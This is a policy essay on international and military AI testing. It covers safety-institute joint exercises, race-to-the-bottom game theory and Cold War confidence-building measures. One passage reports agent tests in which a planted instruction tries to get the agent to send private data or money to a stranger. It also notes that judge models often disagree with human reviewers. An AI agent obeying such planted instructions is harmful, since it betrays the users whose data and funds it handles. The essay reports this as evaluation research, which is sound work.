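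The gap in reading comprehension scores was deliberate. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans gave it detailed ones and had it reason step by step. The test includes questions that the passage cannot answer, to see whether the model invents something. It is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. The drone in the first section, with precision of 60 per cent and recall of 90, would score 72. The Americans scored 9.4 points more than the British, which is a rough measure of how much elicitation can improve performance. A rival who learned the American instructions would get more out of a model it already had, though in this case the techniques were already widely known.

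*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, on AI agents, was the most ambitious. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the ten members tested agents that could use tools such as email or file search. The United States is not among the listed participants, although some testers used software from its AI centre.

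In one strand of the exercise, two models acting as agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Farsi, Korean and Mandarin Chinese. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a false identity. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Human reviewers passed the larger model on about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one on 23 per cent. The best results in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were near 99 per cent.

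A fail in these tests did not always mean that the agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some innocent tasks, if it could not work its tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English ended in this kind of tool failure. Each result also comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most small gaps between languages mean little. Seah and colleagues say that they wanted to learn how to test agents and that the scores were secondary.

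The finding with the clearest military use is that language models often disagreed with people when marking the agents' work. Of the two other models used as judges, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. Testers who need 30,000 trials to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 would want a model to do the marking. But even at a disagreement rate of 15 per cent, the model and human reviewers would disagree on about 4,500 answers, in a test looking for around three real failures. The rate might be lower for simpler tasks, but testers would have to establish that first.

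Another strand on hacking skills showed that findings about elicitation don't carry over easily. British, Australian and European Union testers gave two models puzzles from professional and less demanding hacking contests, and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference, though it had in the reading test. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's performance but didn't affect the other's.

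In July 2026 the network agreed on its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to define what they are measuring first, keep test questions private where possible, and check automatic marking against human judgement. It also has a section on elicitation, a technique that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. The ten governments that published the guidance presumably judged its general advice harmless. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold datasets on weapons of mass destruction and hacking, as well as successful methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

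### Joint work that includes China

Cooperation with China has mostly been academic. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans and was still ahead in 2022, the latest full year of data. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

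The American and Chinese governments both took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Britain organised and published in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report reviewed existing research, so nobody had to reveal anything new, and it gave officials in both countries a common account of the evidence to argue from. The glossaries from the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue are similar. Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those signed by Western developers, but the two groups acted separately.

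American and Chinese government testers do not appear to have tested a model together. They could copy the network's first exercise with very little risk. Each side would run the same public test on the same downloadable models, perhaps one American and one Chinese, and then they would compare scores, code and records. Neither would expose a system of its own, and each could keep its best prompts to itself. They would learn whether they can get the same score from the same model. Unless they can, exchanging scores for anything more sensitive would be pointless.

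### Do civilian findings reach military testers?

Civilian safety research reaches military AI most directly through the models themselves. Given Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting commercial models, if a civilian institute finds a fault before release and the developer repairs it, the military's version has one fewer fault. The institutes also have official links to defence. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on AI and national security that included the Department of Defense, and in 2025 its British counterpart announced that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In both cases the institutes were mainly concerned with what hostile people might do with AI, rather than whether an army's own AI is reliable.

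Testing methods are harder to transfer than repairs. The NAAIMES guidance leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. Military testers need most of these. The guidance also covers only language models, so it is of little use for testing a drone's vision. Some of its advice would suit any test team, such as reading the raw answers before trusting a score. But there appears to be no public example of a military test team changing its procedures because of the network's exercises.

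CSIS favours shared international tests for military AI, which would deliberately link safety research to improving rivals' systems. The tests for early-warning systems would also check for "circuit breakers" to prevent an accidental launch. Early warning is a sensible choice because it is where rivals have most reason to want each other's systems to work. But a state could train its system to pass a published test, so the questions would have to stay secret, and the rivals would again have to agree on who holds them.

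A stronger connection between civilian and military testers would also make cooperation with a rival harder to defend. Civilian research can make an army's AI more reliable only if it reaches the army, but once it does, officials on the other side will ask why their scientists are helping a foreign military, and calling the work civilian will not answer them. The scientists could more easily justify research on problems where their own country benefits from the rival's improvement. For instance, American and Chinese scientists could study known Cold War false alarms, such as the 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistook sunlit clouds for missiles, and work out how an AI system should behave when its sensors disagree. Either country could apply the results to its own early-warning system without showing that system to the other.

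## Would a state test more carefully if it knew how its rival tests?

In the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre described, a state cuts testing short because it expects its rival to do the same. If that expectation is wrong, the rival could correct it by showing how it tests. But the correction will change the state's behaviour only if the state's best choice depends on what the rival does. Whether it does depends on what the state stands to gain and lose.

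### A game with two states

Suppose two states are developing AI for the same military task. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to test fully or cut testing short. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one state. The same numbers apply to the other.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| State tests fully | 4 | 0 |
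| State cuts testing short | 3 | 2 |

If both states test fully, both get reliable systems and neither falls behind. If only one cuts testing short, it fields its system first, but that system is less reliable. The state still testing has nothing in service to match it, which is the worst outcome for that state. If both cut testing short, both have unreliable systems and neither gains a lead.

Let *p* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its rival tests fully. Testing fully is then worth 4*p* on average, and cutting short is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Testing fully is at least as good when

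4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* ≥ 2/3

A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to test fully or cut testing short expects a payoff of 2 from testing fully and 2.5 from cutting testing short, so it cuts testing short. Two such states each end up with 2 when they could have had 4, although neither wanted to exploit the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Information can help a great deal, because a state that becomes sure enough that its rival will test fully will do the same.

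If the value of cutting testing short alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first state to field the system could win a war with it, then cutting short is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any value of *p*. Even a state that is certain its rival tests fully will prefer the 5 from cutting short to the 4 from testing fully. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which information about the rival's testing doesn't change the state's choice, however detailed or well checked it is.

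If the value of being the only state to cut testing short falls to 2, the threshold drops from two thirds to a half, and a state at even odds is willing to test. A smaller prize for being first can therefore have the same effect as better information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of two countries that might race to build superintelligence, in which a smaller winner's advantage similarly makes a stable mutual pause possible.

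It is hard to tell whether real states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth put the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. That would make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt if he thought China was probably cutting corners. Chinese disclosure could change his mind only in the stag hunt.

States may also have a stronger incentive to test than the table assumes. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, "Most important, militaries want their systems to work." Suppose a rival's untested system is so likely to fail that the careful state gets 2.5 instead of 0 when it tests alone. If the other payoffs stay the same, testing fully is better whatever the rival does, so information about the rival's testing again makes no difference. Horowitz's argument gives good reason to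 doubt that every army is in a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't show that armies test enough, since an army can want a system to work and still misjudge whether it does, as the US Army did with Patriot.

Horowitz also gives a reason why payoffs may differ between countries. He expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In his view, states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by fast, automated systems. Learning that a rival tests its early-warning software thoroughly would do little to calm that fear. He presents this as a prediction and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI affects nuclear stability.

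### Aumann's objection to unchecked promises

In the first game, where information can help, a state might simply announce that it tests fully. Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) gives a reason to ignore such announcements. A state that means to test gets 4 if its rival tests and 0 if the rival doesn't, so it wants the rival to believe the announcement and test. A state that means to cut testing short wants the same thing, because it gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if the rival doesn't. Either state would make the announcement, so the rival learns nothing from it.

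A report that careless states find harder to publish is some evidence of care, but it may not be enough to change what the state does. Suppose that a state starts from even odds, and that 90 per cent of careful states and 60 per cent of careless ones would publish a certain report. If its rival publishes, the chance that the rival is careful becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

This estimate is below two thirds, so the state still cuts its testing short, even though what it has learned is true and relevant. If only 20 per cent of careless states could publish the report, the estimate would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. Testing fully would then be worth about 3.3 and cutting testing short about 2.8, so the state would test fully.

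A state that starts from even odds that its rival is careful needs a report that careful states are at least twice as likely to publish as careless ones. If it starts from a 25 per cent chance, it needs a report that careful states are at least six times as likely to publish, and the better of the two reports raises its estimate only to 60 per cent. Disclosure therefore works least well between states that trust each other least, unless one side can check the other's claims.

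Silence also becomes informative once other states expect a report. Suppose a state is 75 per cent sure that its rival tests carefully, and therefore tests fully itself, but the rival does not publish even the weaker report. If one in ten careful states and four in ten careless ones would stay silent, the state's estimate falls to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.1), or about 43 per cent. It then stops testing fully, even if the rival is careful and kept quiet only out of habit or secrecy.

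Aumann's logic is sound, but people do not always follow it. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play several such games for money. One was the two-state game above, with every payoff multiplied by ten and then increased by 50. Before choosing, one player in each pair could send the other a note saying which option the sender intended to choose. Both players chose the cooperative option in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent when nobody could send notes.

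The timing of the note also mattered. In a riskier version of the game, both players cooperated in 88 per cent of cases when the sender wrote the note before choosing, but in only 38 per cent when the sender had already chosen. Without notes, the figure was 13 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate, and seven of those 71 did.

States that report on their testing are often like the sender who has already chosen. An army that describes last year's trials knows whether it held them, and its readers are aware of this. If states react as the students did, they will need more proof to believe a report on past tests than a promise about future ones. But the students had no history of hostility and about ten dollars at stake, so their high rates of cooperation are a poor guide to what rival armies would do.

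Other experiments were less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, concluded that agreements are fragile when players want each other to cooperate regardless of what they themselves plan to do, as Aumann had argued. According to Charness, players in an earlier version of the study exchanged two-way messages and promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time, but did so only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When Charness reran the game with the same payoffs and one-way notes, cooperation was again high. The difference may come from the students, the paper notes or the direction of the messages. Two governments that each publish a statement are closer to the two-way version, in which cooperation was lower.

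*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares the effect of promises with that of seeing what the other player did in the previous round. Promises worked better in games where players had reason to believe them, while seeing past actions worked better in the others. For testing, this favours records that build up over years, such as yearly counts of systems that failed, over declarations of intent.

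A state also has to think about what its rival believes. Suppose that states differ in how sure they must be that a rival will test fully before they will do so themselves, and that their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 102 per cent. About 2 per cent of states have thresholds above 100 per cent, so they always cut testing short. The chance that an unknown rival tests fully is therefore at most 98 per cent, so states that need more certainty than that also cut testing short, leaving about 96 per cent that test fully. States that need more than 96 per cent then drop out, and so on until no state tests fully, even though only about 2 per cent would have cut testing short whatever they believed about their rivals.

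Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that something like this can happen with weapons. Even if almost every state would prefer that nobody armed, a tiny chance of facing one that always arms can make an arms race certain. They also found that if that chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no state gains by abandoning alone) in which states talk first and almost never race. But ignoring all talk is also an equilibrium in games of this kind, and the proof doesn't show how two governments could get from that equilibrium to the first.

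### Knowing how strong a rival is

The information discussed so far is about care, meaning how thoroughly a rival tests. Information about capability covers how good the rival's systems are, or how soon it will have them. The best-known formal models of technology races deal with information about capability, although people sometimes cite them as warnings against openness in general.

The first is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster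 is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and one leads by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety just below *s* − *Δ*. That is worth doing as long as *s* − *Δ*, its chance of winning without a disaster, is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. So the leader cuts its own safety until the two are equal:

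*s* − *Δ* = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = *Δ*/*e* (or 1, if *Δ* is larger than *e*)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. Disaster is therefore most likely when rivals discover that they are nearly level.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average risk under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

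| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. Such a team may already be ahead, so it hesitates to give up safety for an advantage it may not need. This case has little bearing on armies, which know something about their own systems. For them, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Learning the rival's capability raises the risk in the first row, leaves it the same in the second and lowers it in the third.

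When teams know only their own strength, weak teams take the largest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know their rival's strength as well, a strong team also takes large risks if its rival is close behind. Which situation is more dangerous depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Information can therefore raise the danger, but this is not a general argument for secrecy.

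Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states developing a dangerous military technology, luck also plays a part, and a number *m* sets how decisive a lead is. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

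where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20. Risk generally rises with *m*, because a state has more reason to cut corners when a small gain is likely to decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. With the enmity and range of capability used in their main illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) rises above about 6. Below that, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger from states that learn they are close.

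Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

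These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race is evidence that the United States built more weapons, but not that it made them less safe. Khrushchev also did not want to reveal how few missiles he had, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model the decision to disclose. They assume that what each state knows is fixed from the start.

Most military AI also looks less decisive than a race for the first atomic bomb. An army whose drones recognise vehicles six months before its rival's do has an advantage, but probably not a permanent one. The later model is fairly favourable to openness in that case, but not when either side's technology can cause a disaster. Its basic version assumes that only the winner's can, whereas in practice both armies will field drones and either army's may fail. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included both sides' carelessness, the risk rose in every case, because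 each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit.

### Knowing how careful a rival is

In both race models, each side correctly works out how careful a rival of a given strength will be, so it would learn nothing new from a report on the rival's testing. The models therefore don't cover the effect of sharing such information. Real armies have no formula for predicting a rival's care, so testing transparency might help them.

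The equations of Armstrong and colleagues can still show what a binding, visible commitment to safety would do. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and one leads by 0.1. Normally the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it publicly bound itself to complete safety, its rival would overtake it with a safety level just below 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 10 per cent. The leader would lose the race, but its expected value would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. With an enmity of 1, it would get nothing from losing, so it would refuse to bind itself. Rivals may therefore be willing to prove that they are taking care only if they are no more than moderately hostile, even when the proof would make everyone safer.

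*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the question because the firms in its model observe each other's conduct. Two firms develop a technology, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, as in the stag hunt. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If each finds out only after a long delay, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may continue until the disaster happens. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

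They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster, however quickly they can observe each other. If trust is moderate, better observation can at first make things worse, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when observation is fast enough. Two armies might likewise each put off expensive trials until the other has shown that it is running its own. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing to publish on the same day.

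A state that reports how carefully it tests its military AI may also reveal how advanced that AI is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger it has found. The warning helps others protect themselves. But advanced projects find dangers more often, so a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. In the model, laboratories that would lose the most from this reaction stay silent more often.

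Rewards for reporting can make the problem worse without any visible sign. Over a wide range of cases in Ding's model, if a laboratory's return from reporting rises by half, the number of warnings rises by half and so does the chance that each one makes the competitor speed up. Speed-ups therefore become 2.25 times as common (1.5 × 1.5), although the warnings are as accurate as before. But if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower the risk of that accident even after the competitor has responded, so Ding does not conclude that laboratories should keep quiet.

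Ding's model is about laboratories and hazards, but an army that published the results of its drone's final trials would have a similar problem, because its rival would learn both that the army tests and that the drone was nearly ready. Publishing the names of the people who can stop a deployment, or the definition of a severe failure, would reveal much less about timing.

A rival that learns it is behind may not care how the leader tests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Whether they chose unsafe development depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. Defence ministries may behave differently from individuals in a laboratory, because they have lawyers, budgets and test centres. Still, the result suggests that a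 report showing that an army tests carefully could lead a rival to test less carefully if it also shows that the army is ahead.

### Benefits that do not depend on the rival

Transparency about testing could also improve a state's own testing, even if its rival does not respond. First, as Horowitz and Scharre noted, testers can cite a published principle when colleagues in their own bureaucracy want to rush.

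Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme manager values the three months saved by skipping final trials at 3 points and would lose 20 points if someone found out. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 1 point, and the manager skips the trials. If the army has published a rule that an independent director must sign off on those trials, auditors, legislators and journalists know what to ask for, and the chance of discovery rises to 25 per cent. The expected loss is then 5 points, and the manager holds the trials. This calculation doesn't depend on what the rival does, so publishing the rule would lead to the trials being held even in a prisoner's dilemma between the two states.

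No study appears to measure whether armies test more after they publish rules for testing AI. A published rule helps testers only while someone with power over the department is willing to enforce it. The Pentagon's public testing manual did not protect the office that issued it from Hegseth's cuts. Publication may also encourage testers to meet the rule without serving its purpose, for example by holding every trial in good weather.

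Publishing a method also lets outsiders criticise it. If an army disclosed that it counted repeated passes over the same vehicles as separate trials, a competent statistician would object. The AI safety institutes found the bugs in their scoring software only by comparing their work. Only people with clearance can scrutinise a secret method in this way, and they may work for the office that designed it.

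Criticism of this kind could help while users still overrate a new military technology, the period Horowitz considers most dangerous in his 2026 article. He argues that users often begin this way, then trust the technology too little after disappointments, and finally learn what it can do. An army in the first period may believe its system already works and see no need for more tests. Learning that its rival is careful would not correct that mistake, since the mistake is about its own system. A critic's objection might correct it, and so might news that another army's similar systems had failed their trials.

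Horowitz recommends training and education, because he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident about it. He also warns against trusting AI too little. A military that distrusts a reliable early-warning aid, for example, may lose time it could have used to recognise a false alarm. Published test methods could help correct both errors if they show how well a system performs and where it fails. But the rival can also read the criticism and correct its own tests.

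Finally, weaker states can learn from what stronger ones publish. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, argue that sharing evaluations could help countries without large military research programmes, which military AI will affect anyway. They add that disclosing known weaknesses would make governments more accountable to the public. Two of the four authors work at OpenAI, and they give no evidence that any country has improved its testing this way.

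The argument is plausible, though, and the race models partly support it. When states know only their own capability, the weaker ones have the most reason to cut corners, so it helps if they can at least test cheaply and well. Many of them will buy military AI rather than develop it. A small country that imports its drones will probably never fly 2,995 trial flights, but it can copy another army's published criteria into its contract and ask the seller how many flights it made and over what terrain.

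## Have earlier transparency measures made states safer?

It is hard to tell whether a confidence-building measure has prevented an accident or a war, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. States also tend to adopt these measures after a scare or when relations are improving, and either could reduce the danger by itself. Even so, four older arrangements offer some evidence about what openness about AI testing might achieve.

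### Annual returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports, which now cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

These returns are the closest precedent for testing transparency. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine can look much like one that grows it for a weapon, just as a well-tested AI model can look like a badly tested one, so in both cases outsiders depend largely on what the state reports about itself.

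More states now file returns than ever before. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues note that no more than half the members filed in any year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a specialist report on the treaty talks, reports that 113 members, about 60 per cent, filed for 2024. The number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, after the United Nations unit that collects the returns trained officials from 145 countries. About two thirds of the returns filed in 2025 were open only to other member states, so outside experts could not study them.

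Nobody formally checks whether the returns are accurate. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and many worried about errors and omissions, including deliberate ones. The interviewees generally thought the returns helped somewhat, but Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have had no meaningful impact on confidence that states are obeying the treaty.

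One reason may be that few people read the returns. At a meeting on strengthening the treaty, Daniel Feakes, who heads the UN unit, presented a poll of about 60 officials (transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59 per cent never or hardly ever did. The poll covered officials who handle their own country's return, and intelligence analysts may read other countries' returns more often. Feakes also reminded governments that the returns are not a tool for assessing compliance.

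The largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention continued while the Soviet Union was filing returns. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 facilities and 13 agents that Soviet scientists had tested as weapons by 1990. States began exchanging returns in 1987, but the United States and Britain did not formally confront the Soviet government until March 1990, five months after the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain. President Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. The returns did not deter this programme, which began long before them and continued for about five years after the first exchange.

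The United States makes a similar complaint about China. According to The Washington Times (2022), the State Department found that China had filed every year since 1989 without ever declaring two former weapons plants, in Beijing and Lingbao. China denies having had an offensive programme. Three years later, the department was still complaining about missing information (The Washington Times, 2025). If the American finding is right, a state can file every year and leave out something serious. The returns were still of some use, because they gave the United States a specific written statement to compare with its intelligence.

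There appears to be no public case of a return exposing a breach by itself. It is harder to tell whether the returns have deterred any breaches, since a government that decides against a weapons programme rarely announces it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons rare. But that is an argument for the ban rather than the returns, and armies also have practical reasons to avoid weapons that spread with the wind and may infect their own troops.

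The clearest benefit is to the states that file reports. Officials told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information taught them which laboratories their own country had, who ran them and where its laws had gaps. A defence ministry that had to report how many of its AI systems had failed testing might likewise discover that it had not been keeping count.

Reporting forms can also become outdated. States last made major changes to the BWC forms in 1991, and some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought the forms no longer captured the most important research. A form on AI testing drafted in 2021 would probably have had no questions about language models that act as agents. Changing the BWC forms requires consensus, and some interviewees regarded Russia's recent proposals for new questions as politically motivated. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security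 threats*, procedural deadlock stopped the working group on strengthening the treaty from adopting a substantive report in 2025. The group's next session, the last before its deadline, is due to open on 7 December 2026.

### The Vienna Document and the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, requires states to give notice of exercises above 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. It kept the compulsory inspections agreed at Stockholm and added visits to check the data each state supplies about its forces. These inspections and visits deal with troops and tanks, which are much easier to see than laboratory work.

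In August 1987, under the earlier Stockholm rules, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. This was a real change, because Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. Most of Europe was much safer in the following years, but only a little of that was due to the measures. The Soviet Union withdrew from eastern Europe and then collapsed, and a separate treaty led states to destroy more than 50,000 heavy weapons.

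The rules also have a large gap, because a government does not have to give advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves get none. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops as its forces began to seize Crimea. In March, 30 states sent unarmed observers to Ukraine under the Vienna Document, but armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. American officials also accused Russia of breaking the rules outright. The Washington Times (2020) reported that a State Department review of Russian violations included the Vienna Document.

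Russia avoided several procedures before its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In January it refused a Latvian request to inspect areas near Ukraine, citing the pandemic. Russia and Belarus said their joint exercise in February was too small for the notification rules, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops to be in Belarus. On 11 February Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure for questions about unusual military activities. Russia did not answer and stayed away from the meetings that followed. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, the American ambassador told the other states that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

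Other governments had seen Russia's build-up through satellites and their own intelligence, so the Vienna Document added little to what they knew about its size. It did make Russia's silence more suspicious, because a state holding an innocent exercise could easily have answered. But confidence-building measures are meant to prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. This war started because Russia decided to attack, so Ukraine's fears were correct and the measures could not have reassured it.

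Governments could get around a rule on AI testing much as Russia used the exemption for snap exercises. A government that had decided to field an untested system might call it a prototype, an urgent purchase or an upgrade. States would therefore need to report how many systems skipped the normal tests, as well as how many went through them.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies had more success. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, and sometimes dangerously. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

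The 1972 agreement required captains to stay clear of formations, use agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Each country also promised a few days' warning of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail on the high seas. A captain could see at once whether the other ship was obeying the rules, and crews took photographs and film. Naval officers from both countries reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting, mostly out of public view.

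Neither navy published a full record, so the counts are rough. The usual figures show a drop of around 60 per cent, from more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The definition of an incident may have changed between the two periods, and a scraped hull and a near miss each count as one incident.

Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain part of the fall, but not why the numbers stayed lower after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were bad again. Fewer encounters are an unlikely explanation, because the Soviet navy spent far more time in distant waters in the 1970s than in the mid-1960s. Soviet captains may also have become more experienced. On balance, the agreement probably reduced dangerous behaviour, although nobody can say by how much.

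The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent every collision. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and the rules did little to prevent accidents with vessels that nobody could see. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. The navies could settle questions of seamanship at their annual meetings, but they could not resolve disputes over navigation rights.

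### American and Chinese encounters at sea and in the air

The United States and China copied parts of this arrangement with less success. In 1998 they agreed on regular talks about maritime safety between their armed forces. In 2014 they agreed to notify each other of some major military activities and added non-binding rules for encounters at sea, which they extended to the air the next year. As in 1972, crews could see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules.

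Horowitz and Scharre observe in their CNAS paper that incidents continued anyway. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In 2018, with the newer rules in place, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

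These American figures depend on what American officers consider risky, and the number of flights may also have changed. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules had made encounters steadily safer. American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, although the rules had not changed. This suggests that Chinese pilots in the earlier intercepts had been following policy rather than misjudging distances.

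The United States insists on its right to fly and sail near China, and wants Chinese forces to keep a safe distance when it does. China objects to the American presence, and rules that made the patrols safer would also make them easier to continue. The Soviet Union had fewer objections of this kind because it had a global navy of its own, and the Soviet and American navies followed each other's ships.

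The talks were also fragile. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings, among others, in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two sides did not meet again under the 1998 agreement until April 2024. The meetings stopped midway through the period in which the Pentagon counted the most intercepts.

### What AI testing has in common with these cases

Puscas argues that confidence-building measures can be highly effective where states have shared interests and a workable way to carry them out. The four cases fit that view and suggest three more specific conditions.

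| Arrangement | Can others see the conduct? | Do practitioners meet regularly? | Do both sides fear the same accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes, except submarines | Yes, every year | Yes |
| American and Chinese agreements | Yes | Yes, with long gaps | Only partly |
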